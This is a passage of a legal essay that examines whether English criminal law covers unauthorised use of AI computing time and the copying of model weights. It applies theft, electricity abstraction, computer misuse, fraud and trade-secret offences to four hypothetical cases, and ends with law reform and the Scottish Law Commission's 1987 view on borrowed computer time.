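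A prosecutor could cite *R v Dixon* (2015), in which a man working in a New Zealand bar copied security footage of a rugby player onto a USB stick and tried to sell it. New Zealand's Supreme Court held that the digital files were property because they could be identified, had a value and could be transferred, all of which is true of weights. But the English Court of Appeal found *Dixon* of no assistance. The New Zealand judges had interpreted a statute aimed at computers, and had treated digital files rather as if they were physical objects, an approach academics have criticised.

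The defence would begin with *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Nai-Keung* (1987), which the prosecution also needs. A company director had sold textile export quotas behind his colleague's back, and the Privy Council held that the quotas were property. The court in *Lakeman* took two signs of property from that decision: people freely buy and sell the thing, and someone can deal with it dishonestly in a way that "deprives the owner of the benefit it confers". Weights show the first sign, because a developer may sell or license them. The second is harder to show, because a developer whose weights have been copied can still use and sell them.

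The prosecutor might reply that the benefit lies in being the only one who has the weights. This exclusivity has commercial value, and for a restricted model it may matter more than the revenue. But the university in *Oxford v Moss* also lost exclusivity, and the Court of Appeal has endorsed an Australian judge's 1943 remark that a monopoly of knowledge can be valuable without the knowledge being property. If exclusivity made weights property, it would also be hard to explain why a confidential spreadsheet or an engineer's drawing was not property, and an employee who emailed one home might be a thief.

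No English court appears to have decided the point. If someone only copied the weights, the defence seems to have the stronger argument, mainly because the court in *Lakeman* could have treated useful data as property and deliberately avoided doing so. The answer might be different if someone copied the weights and then deleted the developer's only version. The developer would then have lost something in the ordinary sense, and a court would probably be reluctant to find that there was no theft.

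Some lawyers think *Lakeman* already goes too far. An article in Solicitors Journal argues that the court confused rivalrousness with control. A password may give a player control of some gold, but the gold is still only a database entry that Jagex can rewrite at any time. The article warns that, on the court's reasoning, an email account would also be property, because a password protects that too. This is a fair worry about Case 2, where the outsiders had only a contractor's login. If access to an account were property, using someone else's password might look like theft of the account, which would be a large change in the law to base on a case about a video game.

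### Copyright doesn't rescue the charge

The developer might argue that its property is the copyright in the weights, rather than the data. The Court of Appeal doubted that intellectual property can be stolen under the Theft Act, though it didn't need to decide the point. Copyright law has its own definition of infringement and criminal offences. A simpler objection is that a person who makes an illegal copy infringes the copyright but doesn't take it away, and the owner can still enforce it against them.

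Lawyers also dispute whether weights have copyright at all. Copyright protects original works, which normally means works that reflect their author's own creative choices. People at the developer choose the model's design, the training data and many of the settings, but a program adjusts the individual weights automatically, and no one could say why a particular weight has the value it does. A developer can reply that a photograph can be original even though the photographer doesn't choose each speck of colour.

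The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. This rule might apply to AI training, but the weights would still have to count as a literary work or one of the other protected kinds, and it is unclear how something without a human author can be original in the usual sense.

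If copyright protects weights, a court has a reason to leave copying to copyright law instead of treating it as theft. If it doesn't, the court no longer has that reason, but the developer also has no copyright to call stolen, and the question is again whether the data itself can be stolen.

### When borrowing counts as keeping

Even if a court held that weights are property, the employee in Case 3, who deletes the copy on Sunday night, could argue that they never meant to deprive the company of anything. The prosecutor's best hope of answering that argument is section 6 of the *Theft Act 1968*, which treats some people as intending to deprive the owner permanently even though they expect the owner to get the thing back.

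The main rule applies to someone who intends to treat the property as theirs "to dispose of", regardless of the owner's rights. Borrowing can be enough, but only if its length and circumstances make it "equivalent to an outright taking or disposal". A second rule covers someone who parts with another person's property on a condition they may not be able to meet. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the examples of borrowing a season ticket until most of its benefit has gone and pawning another person's belongings.

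The leading case on borrowing closely resembles Case 3. Lloyd was the chief projectionist at the Odeon in Barking. Over several months he took films from the cinema and passed them to two other men, who made pirate copies and gave the films back for him to return. A jury convicted all three of conspiracy to steal, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1985. E-Law Resources' *R v Lloyd, Bhuee & Ali*, a study guide, reproduces the main part of Lord Lane's judgment. He held that borrowing is never enough for theft unless the borrower means to return the thing so changed that "all its goodness or virtue has gone". One of his examples was someone who takes a torch battery intending to return it flat.

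The films in Lloyd came back in working order, and the cinema could still show them to a paying audience. Lord Lane accepted that the piracy did grave harm to the owners' commercial interests, but that harm came from the copies, and the films were worth as much as before. The employee in Case 3 has an even easier defence, because the AI company is never without its weights, while the Odeon was without its film for a few hours.

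The government declined to change the law of theft when a peer asked about *Lloyd*. Lord Lucas of Chilworth, a trade minister, replied that nothing more was necessary because Parliament had substantially increased the penalties for film piracy in 1983, after the events in the case (Hansard, 1985). The government was content for copyright law to punish the copying. A developer whose weights may have no copyright cannot be as sure that copyright law would punish someone for copying them.

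A developer could argue that copying a secret model's weights does use up their value. Richard Card, a criminal law professor, thinks that a student like Moss does steal the exam paper if he borrows it to copy it, because a paper that a candidate has already seen is useless as an exam. All its goodness has gone, even though the sheet is undamaged. Similarly, if a rival or a hostile government gets the weights, the original model still runs well but no longer gives the developer an advantage.

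This argument is stronger than it first appears, and *Lloyd* doesn't quite rule it out, because the films in that case were going to be shown to the public anyway. But it depends on what the borrower intends. An employee who plans to show the copy to nobody doesn't intend to destroy the secret. They may be reckless about destroying it if they keep the copy on a badly protected rented server, but the courts have been divided over how far section 6 covers people who take risks.

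In *Lloyd*, Lord Lane suggested that section 6 added little to the old law. In *Fernandes* (1996), the Court of Appeal read the section more widely, saying it may cover a person who dishonestly deals with someone else's property knowing that they are risking its loss. In *Vinall & Anor v R* (2011), the court found this view compelling. Even on the wider reading, the charge doesn't fit Case 3 well, because the company would still have the weights if a stranger obtained them from the rented server.

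### Disregarding the owner is not enough

*R v Mitchell* (2008) shows why running a secret model for one's own amusement is not enough for theft, even if it looks like treating the model as one's own. A gang took a woman's BMW, by force or the threat of force, to use as a getaway car. They abandoned it a few miles away with the engine running, the lights flashing and the doors open. Robbery requires theft, and the Court of Appeal held that there was no evidence of theft.

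Lord Justice Rix accepted that everything about the episode showed disregard for the owner's rights, but so does any taking of a car without permission. Section 6 also contains the words "to dispose of", and the gang had only wanted a car for the evening. *Criminal law* (2008), a case digest in the New Law Journal, states the rule much as *Lloyd* did, that for borrowing to amount to theft, the borrower must intend to return the thing with no practical value left in it.

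It is easy to confuse a short taking with theft. In *Vinall*, youths punched a boy off his bicycle, walked off with it and left it by a bus shelter about 50 yards away. The Court of Appeal thought a jury could treat abandoning the bicycle as evidence of what the youths had intended when they took it, but quashed their robbery convictions because the judge had confused the taking with the later abandonment. It contrasted *Mitchell* with a 1984 case in which men took two briefcases from a parked car, hid one in a hedge and left the other in a public lavatory. A court could infer theft in the 1984 case because the owner was unlikely to get the briefcases back. LCCSA's *R v Samuel Michael Zerei* (2012) notes a later robbery case in which the judge failed to separate an intention to deprive the owner permanently from a short taking of a car.

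In Case 2, the users may also have had no plan to stop. In *R v Warner* (1970), a man hid a colleague's tools at work, and the Court of Appeal said that an intention to deprive the owner of them indefinitely could be enough. The Discord group apparently meant to use Mythos indefinitely, until Anthropic shut them out. But Warner's victim couldn't use his tools while they were hidden, whereas Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos throughout. A longer intrusion would therefore not have brought the users any closer to theft of the weights.

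The same is true of an employee who copies weights and keeps them for ever. They intend to have the weights permanently, but not to deprive the company of them permanently. This is awkward for anyone who wants an AI version of the joyriding offence, because theft covers a driver who intends to keep the car but may well not cover an employee who intends to keep the copy.

### The drive in the employee's bag

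A company drive holding the weights is ordinary physical property, so an employee who dishonestly takes it and means to keep it, sell it or throw it away steals it. If they mean to return it within days, they are in the same position as Moss with the exam paper. If they copy the weights onto their own drive, they haven't taken any physical object.

The drive might be worth a few hundred pounds, and the model on it a few hundred million. A court could perhaps consider the drive's contents when sentencing, but the conviction would still be for stealing a drive, much as the man who took the Goya could be convicted only of taking the frame. The conviction would also depend on the employee having taken a physical drive, even though the employee could have done the same harm over the internet.

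### Is an hour of processing time property?

Unlike weights, compute is rivalrous, and an hour of a chip's time cannot be recovered. Cloud companies sell processing time openly at published prices. Processing time therefore seems to show both signs that *Lakeman* took from the export quota case: people buy and sell it, and a dishonest user deprives the owner of its benefit.

The requirement of permanent deprivation would also be easy to meet if the property were an hour of the chip's time, because the employee in Case 1 has used up the whole hour, like the torch battery. If the property is the chip itself, the employee has only borrowed it and will leave it in good working order on Monday. The result depends almost entirely on how the prosecutor describes the thing taken, and a similar choice, between gold and data, decided *Lakeman*.

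However, it is doubtful whether an hour of processing time is a thing. A gold piece stays in a player's account until someone spends it, and an export quota exists until its holder uses or sells it, but an hour on a chip disappears whether or not anybody uses it. It is more natural to call processing time a service, and Parliament has made it a separate offence to obtain services dishonestly, which suggests that it didn't regard them as property that people could already steal. The Court of Appeal also warned that not everything people speak of as stolen is property under the Act, so even if American prosecutors say that Charles Parks "stole" cloud computing, it may not be property in England.

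The case for theft is stronger where the owner already holds a definite entitlement. Suppose a start-up has bought £10,000 of cloud credits, and an intruder spends £8,000 of them on private jobs. The credits look a lot like gold pieces, and the start-up no longer has the ones the intruder spent. A research group that had booked a cluster exclusively for June might make a similar argument if someone else used it for most of the month, since the booking would be like the borrowed season ticket.

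Many cloud customers pay in arrears, though. An intruder who uses their account, as in Case 4, runs up a bill instead of using up a balance the customer already has. The customer may be just as badly off, but a new debt is harder to describe as stolen property than a balance that has been used up.

### The electricity offence

English law doesn't treat electricity as property that a person can steal, so section 13 of the Theft Act creates a separate offence, *Abstracting of electricity*. A person commits it if they dishonestly use electricity without due authority, or dishonestly cause it to be wasted or diverted. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Under Dutch law, electricity can be stolen, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court drew on an earlier ruling about stolen electricity when it upheld a conviction for stealing a RuneScape mask and amulet from a 13-year-old.

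Read literally, section 13 covers quite a lot of unauthorised computing. A chip draws more power when working than when idle, so anyone who submits a job makes the data centre use more electricity. The section sets no minimum amount, and the Crown Prosecution Service notes that the defendant need not have tampered with a meter.

The defence could answer that the data centre's operator, not the person at the keyboard, uses the electricity. This argument is reasonable for someone typing questions into a hosted model from another country. It is weaker for an employee who deliberately fills a cluster with private jobs, because they have chosen to do something that inevitably draws power. Location may also be a problem, because the chips could be in Virginia or Finland, and a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that an English offence covers electricity used there.

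An employee's liability under section 13 would depend mostly on the words "dishonestly" and "without due authority". Perlego's *Computer Science*, a computing textbook, uses an old comparison to argue that because using the firm's electric typewriter for personal business isn't a crime, private use of its computer shouldn't be one either. But section 13 doesn't exempt typewriters. The typist is safe because few people would call it dishonest to type a letter at work, and many employers wouldn't mind. An engineer who trains a small hobby model might rely on the same tolerance, but one who disguised a month of private jobs as company work could not.

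Even where the section 13 charge fits, it covers only the electricity used. Suppose that a chip and its cooling use one kilowatt, that electricity costs 25p per kilowatt-hour, and that the chip would rent for £2 an hour. An employee who takes over 64 chips for a 48-hour weekend uses about £770 of electricity and more than £6,100 of computing, so the charge covers about an eighth of the loss. In Case 2 it would cover almost none of what Anthropic cared about. Charging joyriders with stealing petrol had the same defect, but section 13 carries a much heavier penalty than the offence of taking a car, which replaced that charge. The maximum is five years under section 13 and six months for taking a car.

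The table applies both offences to the four cases, assuming in each that the prosecution can prove dishonesty.

| Case | Theft | Section 13 (electricity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: private jobs on the employer's cluster | Doubtful, because processing time may not be property | Arguable if the jobs were outside the employee's authority |
| 2: restricted model used through a contractor's login | Very unlikely, because the owner keeps the weights and the use of them | Arguable on a literal reading, but for a trivial amount |
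| 3: weights copied for a weekend, then deleted | Very unlikely for the weights; possible for a company drive that the employee means to keep | Poor fit, because the employee pays for the rented server |
| 4: AI jobs run on stolen cloud credentials | Arguable if the intruder spends prepaid credits; doubtful if they run up a bill | Arguable, but the electricity is the cloud provider's and the main loss is the account holder's |

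## Which other English offences already cover it?

Computer misuse law fits most of the four cases better than theft does. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to knowingly use a program without permission, whether or not the person copies anything or means to keep it. The outsiders in Cases 2 and 4 would almost certainly be guilty. The employee in Case 1 would be much harder to convict, because they have a valid login and use it for the wrong purpose.

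### The unauthorised access offence

The prosecution must prove that the defendant made a computer perform some function, intending to access a program or data in that computer or another. It must also prove that the access was unauthorised and that the defendant knew this at the time.

Section 17 defines "access" broadly. A person secures access to a program or data by altering or erasing it, copying or moving it, using it, or having the computer output it. They use a program if they cause a computer to execute it. Someone who types a question into a hosted model causes a computer in the data centre to run software that applies the weights and sends back an answer, so they have used at least one program. A court wouldn't have to decide whether the weights themselves are a program or data, because the offence covers both.

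Unlike the joyriding offence, section 1 doesn't require anything to move. The prosecution also doesn't have to identify any property, prove dishonesty or show that the owner lost anything.

Wilson (2019) points out in *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that the offence consists of causing a computer to perform a function, not of obtaining access. Someone who tries a stolen password that no longer works has therefore committed it.

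*Ellis v DPP* (2001) is probably the nearest English case to joyriding with a computer. A graduate used university computers that other people had left logged in, mostly to look at websites. He compared this to picking up a newspaper that someone had left behind. The High Court upheld his convictions under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, although he had only borrowed computers that nobody was using.

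The maximum sentence under section 1 is two years in prison, four times the maximum for taking a car. Section 1 is also stricter because it has no equivalent of the joyrider's defence of honestly believing that the owner would have agreed. A computer user who thought the owner wouldn't mind has to argue that they didn't know the access was unauthorised, which is harder if they never asked.

In Case 2, the Discord users who reached Mythos through a contractor's login would have little defence if an English court could try them. Courts do imprison people for using other people's logins. In 2018 Mustafa Kasim received a six-month sentence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 for using colleagues' logins to look up thousands of customer records, and he had continued to do so after leaving the company.

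### A valid login and a forbidden purpose

Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and doesn't have consent from anybody who is. That phrase causes most of the difficulty in applying the test to employees, and two cases from the 1990s support different readings of it.

In the earlier case, The Independent reported, Paul Bignell and Victoria Parker, two police constables who were having an affair, obtained six checks from the Police National Computer on two cars belonging to the new boyfriend of Bignell's wife, with no police reason for doing so. The newspaper's law report, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell*, records that in May 1997 the Divisional Court found no offence under section 1 because the officers had stayed within their authorised level of access. On this view, the Act was for people who break into computers, and it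 left a permitted user's motives to other laws.

The second case concerned a much larger fraud. *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), a report from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, describes how the United States sought Allison's extradition for conspiring with a credit analyst at American Express in Florida. The analyst was assigned to particular customers' accounts, but her login also let her open others. She passed on details from accounts not assigned to her, and her associates used forged cards to take about $1 million from cash machines.

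The Divisional Court followed *Bignell* and held that section 1 didn't apply, since the analyst had permission to look at data of that kind. The House of Lords disagreed. XpertHR's *Computer misuse* summarises the ruling as holding that permission to see one piece of data doesn't give an employee authority to see other data of the same kind. The "kind" in question is the kind of access, such as viewing or copying, not the kind of data.

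The Lords also corrected a misreading of the word "control". *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another*, a case digest, notes that the judges in *Bignell* had read "control" as a noun and treated "control access" as something the constables possessed. The Lords read it as a verb, so a person entitled to control access is someone who can decide who gets in. Having a login doesn't give a constable or a contractor that power.

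But the Lords did not say that the constables should have been convicted. The constables had asked a computer operator to run the checks, and the operator had authority to answer police requests made in the proper form. On that view of the facts, nobody had gained unauthorised access. The constables could have faced a data protection charge, but that would be little use to an AI company, because model weights and processing time are not ordinarily personal data.

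### The engineer with a private job

Suppose an engineer has permission to train company models on a cluster and opens another team's weights, knowing they have no permission to use them. After *Allison*, this is fairly clearly unauthorised access, because the engineer is in the same position as the analyst who opened customer accounts without permission.

Case 1 is different because the engineer uses the machines and software provided for work, but for a private job. A defence lawyer would argue that *Allison* was about which accounts the analyst opened, not why she opened them. If the kinds of access are those listed in section 17, the engineer had consent to "use" the cluster's software, and training a hobby model is still use. The prosecutor would reply that employers consent to use for particular purposes, and that this one consented only to company jobs.

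A court would probably convict if the company had told its engineers in writing that private jobs were unauthorised and the engineer had disguised one as company work. It would probably acquit if the only rule was a line in the staff handbook about using equipment responsibly, because the offence also requires the engineer to know that the access is unauthorised. No reported English case seems to settle the point for private jobs on a machine the engineer is allowed to use.

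Section 1 also fits awkwardly because it protects programs and data, not processing time, and the engineer may have brought their own code and data. The employer's programs that the engineer used would be things like the login system and the scheduler, which puts jobs in a queue. The charge might therefore be based on a few seconds' use of the scheduler, which would poorly describe a weekend's use of 64 chips.

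The All Party Internet Group's *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), the report of an inquiry by MPs and peers, considered *Bignell* and *Allison* and saw no pressing need to change the law. The inquiry thought that *Allison* had dealt with authorisation in considerable detail and had overridden part of *Bignell*. Its conclusion was reasonable at the time, when witnesses had shown it no practical problem. But it was mainly concerned with access to information, and *Allison* is less helpful where the employer objects to losing machine time.

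### More serious computer offences

Section 2 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers someone who commits the basic unauthorised access offence intending to commit, or help someone else commit, a more serious one. The further offence must be one for which an adult with no previous convictions could be sentenced to at least five years in prison. It doesn't matter if the intruder plans to commit it on another day or if it turns out to be impossible. The maximum sentence under section 2 is five years.

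Section 2 would fit the outsiders in Case 2 well if they had wanted Mythos for breaking into other systems, but Bloomberg's source said they avoided such work. Section 2 also covers unauthorised access with intent to commit an offence that carries a maximum sentence of five years, as dishonestly using electricity does. A person who logs in without authority to run a job that uses a lot of electricity could therefore, in theory, be guilty under section 2.

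Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair computers and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. They must also either intend to impair a computer or program, make data unreliable, or hinder access to programs or data, or be reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough.

Section 3 might suit Case 1 better than section 1 does. Liability under section 3 depends on whether the person had consent to the act, not to a kind of access, so the prosecutor can concentrate on the private job. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), which the High Court decided on an earlier version of the section, a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. His lawyers argued that a mail server exists to receive email. The court held that the owner's implied consent didn't cover a flood of messages meant to disrupt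 the system, and the judges found it helpful to ask what the company would have said if he had requested permission first.

An employer would presumably refuse a request to mine cryptocurrency for a month, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the engineer intended to impair the cluster's operation or was reckless about doing so. A chip that is busy with a private job is working normally, so the better argument is that colleagues' programs ran more slowly or had to wait. An engineer who knew that the cluster was full might well be reckless about that, but one who used only idle chips, and set the job to stop whenever anyone else needed them, would not be. The same hobby model could therefore lead to a charge carrying up to ten years in prison, or possibly to no charge, depending on how busy the cluster was.

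Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 to cover unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, or a country's economy or national security. The defendant must intend the damage or be reckless about it. The UK government's *Serious Crime Act 2015 Fact sheet* links the change to a 2010 strategy that ranked hostile cyber attacks as a "tier one" threat to national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or creates a significant risk of death, illness, injury or serious damage to national security.

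Most short-term use of AI would fall far short of this offence. But the employee in Case 3 might have copied a model as good at hacking as Mythos onto a badly protected server, knowing that criminals might find it. A prosecutor could then argue that the copying itself created a significant risk of serious damage, even if the employee deleted everything on Sunday. The damage need not follow directly from the act, and the act need not be its only cause. Proving the charge would require good evidence about both the server and the model, and bringing it would be ambitious if nothing had happened. Still, the law already has a very heavy penalty available for the most dangerous short-term copying.

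Section 3A deals with tools, and sets a maximum of two years in prison for making, supplying or obtaining an "article", including data, for use in some of the other offences. Members of a network like Storm-2139 who collected and passed on working credentials would risk prosecution under this section, even if someone else logged in.

### Services that somebody pays for

Someone who runs AI jobs on a stranger's cloud account obtains a service at the stranger's expense, and fraud describes this better than hacking. The law used to be weak here because, as the All Party Internet Group noted, courts had held that a person could not "deceive" a machine. Someone who tricked an automated system into providing a service might therefore have committed no deception offence.

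Under section 11 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits an offence by obtaining services through a dishonest act, without paying for them in full, where the provider supplies them on the basis that somebody pays. The person must know that this is, or might be, the basis of supply, and must intend that full payment will not be made. The offence does not require deception. The government's explanatory notes give the example of someone who climbs over a wall to watch a football match without buying a ticket. The maximum sentence is five years' imprisonment.

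Cloud computing in Case 4 is plainly a service that the provider sells. The defence might argue that the intruder didn't intend the bill to go unpaid, because the account holder was going to pay it. A court would probably reject this argument, but the statute's wording gives it some support, particularly if the account holder had bought credits in advance.

The prosecutor can avoid the argument by charging fraud by false representation, which carries up to ten years in prison. Someone who enters stolen credentials represents that they have authority to use the account, and the Act expressly covers representations to automated systems. The prosecutor must prove that the intruder was dishonest, knew that the representation was or might be untrue, and intended to make a gain or cause a loss in money or other property. An intruder who knows that a stranger will be billed will find it hard to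 deny that intent.

Section 11 suits a stranger who cheats a cloud company much better than an employee who uses their employer's cluster without permission. Staff don't normally pay to use the cluster, so the employer isn't providing a service on the basis of payment. Some companies charge each department's budget for the computing it uses, but a transfer between internal budgets may not be payment in the ordinary sense. If the company rents the cluster from a cloud provider, there is certainly a paid service, but the company pays for it in full, including the employee's private job.

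The same point may exclude Case 2. If a developer gives its outside testers free access to a restricted model, someone who misuses a tester's login hasn't avoided a payment that anyone expected. The developer wanted to control who used the model.

### Abusing a position of trust

Section 4 of the Fraud Act is more likely to cover misuse by employees. It applies to people whose position carries an expectation that they will safeguard another person's financial interests, or not act against them. They commit fraud if they dishonestly abuse that position, intending to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss. The maximum sentence is ten years.

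The explanatory notes mention an employee of a software company who clones its products to sell them. An employee of an AI company who copied weights for sale would be in much the same position. The charge is more difficult in Case 3, where the employee shows the copy to nobody and sells nothing, because the Act counts only gains and losses of money or other property. If the weights aren't property, having the use of them for a weekend isn't a gain. The prosecutor would have to prove that the employee intended to expose the company to a financial risk, when the employee may only have hoped that nothing would go wrong.

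In Case 1, the result depends on what the private job is for. Khoo mined cryptocurrency on his client's supercomputers, and the gain was money in his own account. A hobby model is harder to value. If the company rents its chips by the hour, the employee may know the job is virtually certain to increase the bill, and a jury could treat that as intending a loss. If the company owns the chips, the only extra expense may be electricity. Whether the employee holds the necessary "position" is also arguable. The manager of a computing budget is clearly expected to protect the employer's money, but it is less obvious that an intern with a login is.

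Temporary gains and losses are enough for fraud, so the employee can't answer the charge by promising to put everything back.

### Trade secrets and foreign powers

Weights that a developer keeps private are a good example of a trade secret, but England has no general offence of taking trade secrets. In 2004 the All Party Internet Group urged the Law Commission to speed up its work on trade secrets so that the law could deal with "theft of data". Parliament has since created a trade secrets offence, but only for cases connected with foreign states.

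The UK's *National Security Bill*, which became the National Security Act 2023, placed the offence of "obtaining or disclosing trade secrets" in a part about espionage, sabotage and people acting for foreign powers. Under section 2 of the Act, a person commits the offence if they obtain, copy, record, keep, disclose or provide access to a trade secret when they know, or ought reasonably to know, that they have no authority to do so. A trade secret is information that experts in the field don't generally know, that would lose value if they did, and that its holder would be expected to protect. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

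The prosecution must also prove that the foreign power condition is met. It is met if the person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power and knows, or ought reasonably to know, that they are doing so. It is also met if they intend their conduct to benefit a foreign power, even if they have no particular one in mind. Governments and their agencies are foreign powers. A foreign company isn't one merely because it is foreign, so an engineer who takes weights to a commercial rival abroad may fall outside the offence unless there is evidence of a state's involvement.

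For weights, this offence avoids nearly every problem with theft, because copying or keeping them is enough and the owner need not lose anything. An employee who copied a model on Friday for a foreign intelligence service would be guilty even if they deleted it on Sunday. The employee in Case 3 would not be guilty, because they have no foreign power in mind.

### The four cases again

The table assumes that an English court has jurisdiction and that the prosecution can prove what the defendant knew.

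| Case | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Fraud Act 2006 | National Security Act 2023, section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: private jobs on the employer's cluster | Section 1 uncertain, depending on the limits the employer set; section 3 if the employee was at least reckless about slowing other work | Section 11 unlikely; abuse of position possible, especially if the job makes money | No, because the employee takes no trade secret |
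| 2: restricted model used through a contractor's login | Section 1 very likely; section 2 if the users planned a serious further offence | Doubtful, unless the access was a paid service | Only with a foreign power, and it is unclear that querying a model "obtains" the secret |
| 3: weights copied for a weekend, then deleted | Section 1 likely for the copying; doubtful for running the copy; section 3ZA only in an extreme case | Abuse of position doubtful without a plan to make money or cause a loss | Only with a foreign power |
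| 4: AI jobs run on stolen cloud credentials | Section 1 very likely; section 3A for obtaining the credentials | False representation likely; section 11 arguable | Normally no, because the intruder takes no trade secret |

In Case 3, section 1 is likely to apply because copying is a separate kind of access. Under *Allison*, permission to run the weights on company machines isn't permission to copy them elsewhere. The employee would have a stronger defence if their job included moving weights between machines, since they could say they had consent to copy and merely chose the wrong destination. A clear rule against sending weights outside the company would largely defeat that argument.

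### What the offences miss

The most practical gap is in Case 1, where someone who is allowed to use the system uses it for a forbidden purpose. If the private job makes no money and doesn't slow anyone down, the prosecutor may have to rely on section 1 and on how carefully the employer worded its permission. The main alternative, the electricity offence, covers only a fraction of the cost.

The Act may also not cover use of the weights after they have been copied. By Saturday morning, the employee in Case 3 is running them on a server they have rented. A prosecutor could argue that each run is a new offence, because the Act refers to control of access to "the program or data" rather than to the computer, and the company never agreed to let anyone run its weights there. But on that reading, anyone who opened a leaked spreadsheet on their own laptop, knowing that its owner objected, might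 also be guilty of computer misuse, so a court would probably prefer to say that the offence ended with the copying. The employee can still be convicted of making the copy, but the charge would be the same whether they used the weights for a weekend or a year.

Whether weights are property matters more for a friend to whom the employee gives the copy, because the friend hasn't accessed the company's computers. If weights aren't property, they can't be stolen goods, so the offence of handling stolen goods doesn't apply. A friend who asked for the copy may have encouraged or conspired in the employee's offence, but one who only received it did neither. If the friend wanted a powerful model for hacking, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 might apply, because the weights would be data obtained for use in computer misuse. A friend who only wanted to try the model may have committed no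 offence, leaving aside any copyright in it.

In its *Review of the Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2023), the Home Office asked whether there should be a power to act against people who possess or use data that someone else obtained through computer misuse. Its example was personal data, not AI. The Act still contains no offence of possessing or using such data. A new offence would have to protect journalists and security researchers, who often handle leaked material for good reasons.

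Lord Justice Buxton gave the 2004 inquiry a useful test for gaps like these. He thought Parliament was unlikely to find time for amendments unless their supporters could point to real cases where the criminal law should control the conduct, there was enough evidence of it, and the existing Act prevented a prosecution.

None of the three gaps clearly passes yet. No public example has been confirmed of anyone running stolen frontier weights or receiving them from someone else. People certainly do use their employers' machines for private work, but Khoo, the best-documented offender, made money and slowed the computers down, so an English prosecutor could have chosen between charges. Reformers' strongest example would be a large, harmless-looking private job that a court felt unable to punish, but no such case seems to be on record.

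### Does section 1 already cover too much?

Some lawyers would object to filling the gaps because they think the basic offence, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, is already too wide. Wilson argues that Parliament created section 1 to protect the integrity of computers from hackers, and that it now gives data a criminal protection that the general law was never meant to give it. Since whether access is unauthorised depends on the owner's consent, a company's internal policies and terms of service can determine what is criminal, and conduct that would otherwise be a breach of contract becomes an offence because it involved a computer.

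This criticism applies most strongly to the engineer in Case 1. An employer could try to make every private job a crime by rewriting its acceptable-use policy, without Parliament changing the law. It could also excuse a favoured employee for the same behaviour by saying afterwards that it hadn't minded. In the joyriding cases about lorry drivers, the courts at least had their own test of whether the driver had treated the lorry as his to control.

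It is less persuasive for Cases 2 and 4, because people who use a stranger's credentials don't need to read terms of service to know they lack permission. Wilson also objects that section 1, which was meant to supplement broader criminal offences, overlaps with them and needs less evidence, so in practice it may be replacing them. In Case 4, that would mean a maximum sentence of two years for conduct that may deserve to be called fraud.

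Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has produced some harsh results. In 2005 a magistrates' court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant. He had donated to a tsunami appeal online, begun to worry that the website was a fake, and typed in a web address designed to test it. He took and damaged nothing, but the court fined him £400.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The current campaign to change the Act is mainly for people like Cuthbert. The CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) argues that the law criminalises good-faith research into security weaknesses. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. A campaign spokesperson told Computer Weekly that this was "a major breakthrough".

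Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 two opposition MPs, Freddie van Mierlo and Ben Spencer, proposed amending a cyber security bill to require reviews of the Act. They withdrew both amendments after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May the government announced in the King's Speech that it would update the Act through a new National Security Bill, separate from the one that became law in 2023. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that the plans also included "Cyber Crime Risk Orders", which could restrict people the authorities consider a continuing threat.

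The promised defence turned out to be narrow. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published by The Record, cites people briefed on the plans as saying that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems by British nationals with a particular accreditation. About 300 people hold one, or 0.4% of the workforce. They would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, without checking that it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, so it was unclear whether the defence would cover tests by an AI system.

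Ministers seem to worry that a wider defence would give criminals a legal excuse. One researcher who entered a criminal's network during an investigation said a senior police officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Such discretion probably keeps many harmless cases out of court, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs insurance, or to an engineer whose employer is angry enough to call the police.

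As of 3 December 2026, the bill was still "forthcoming" (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The government also plans to use it to ban some organisations from paying ransoms to hackers. Nothing the government has announced would settle whether a permitted user commits an offence by running a private job, or create an offence of receiving copied weights. A defence limited to scanning would not help the defendants in any of the four cases.

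## How have other laws and law reformers treated borrowed computer time?

In the 1970s and 1980s, large computers were expensive and many people shared each one. Students and office staff sometimes used them for unapproved work, and courts and law reformers had to decide whether this was a crime and, if so, whether it was theft. Law reformers in Scotland decided that it should not be a crime.

### A neighbour's lathe

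The Scottish Law Commission's *Computer Crime* (1987), a report by Scotland's official law reform body, divides computer misuse into eight categories. One is the unauthorised borrowing of discs or tapes, which a person can copy quickly and then return. Another is the unauthorised use of computer time or facilities. The distinction between these two categories is close to the one between copying AI weights and using compute.

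The Commission expected that people who used computer time without permission would normally be insiders with legitimate access for some purposes. Its examples ranged from working out permutations for a football pools coupon to private research that might compete with the employer's own. It doubted that any of this was criminal in Scotland, "apart perhaps from a somewhat inappropriate charge of theft of electricity".

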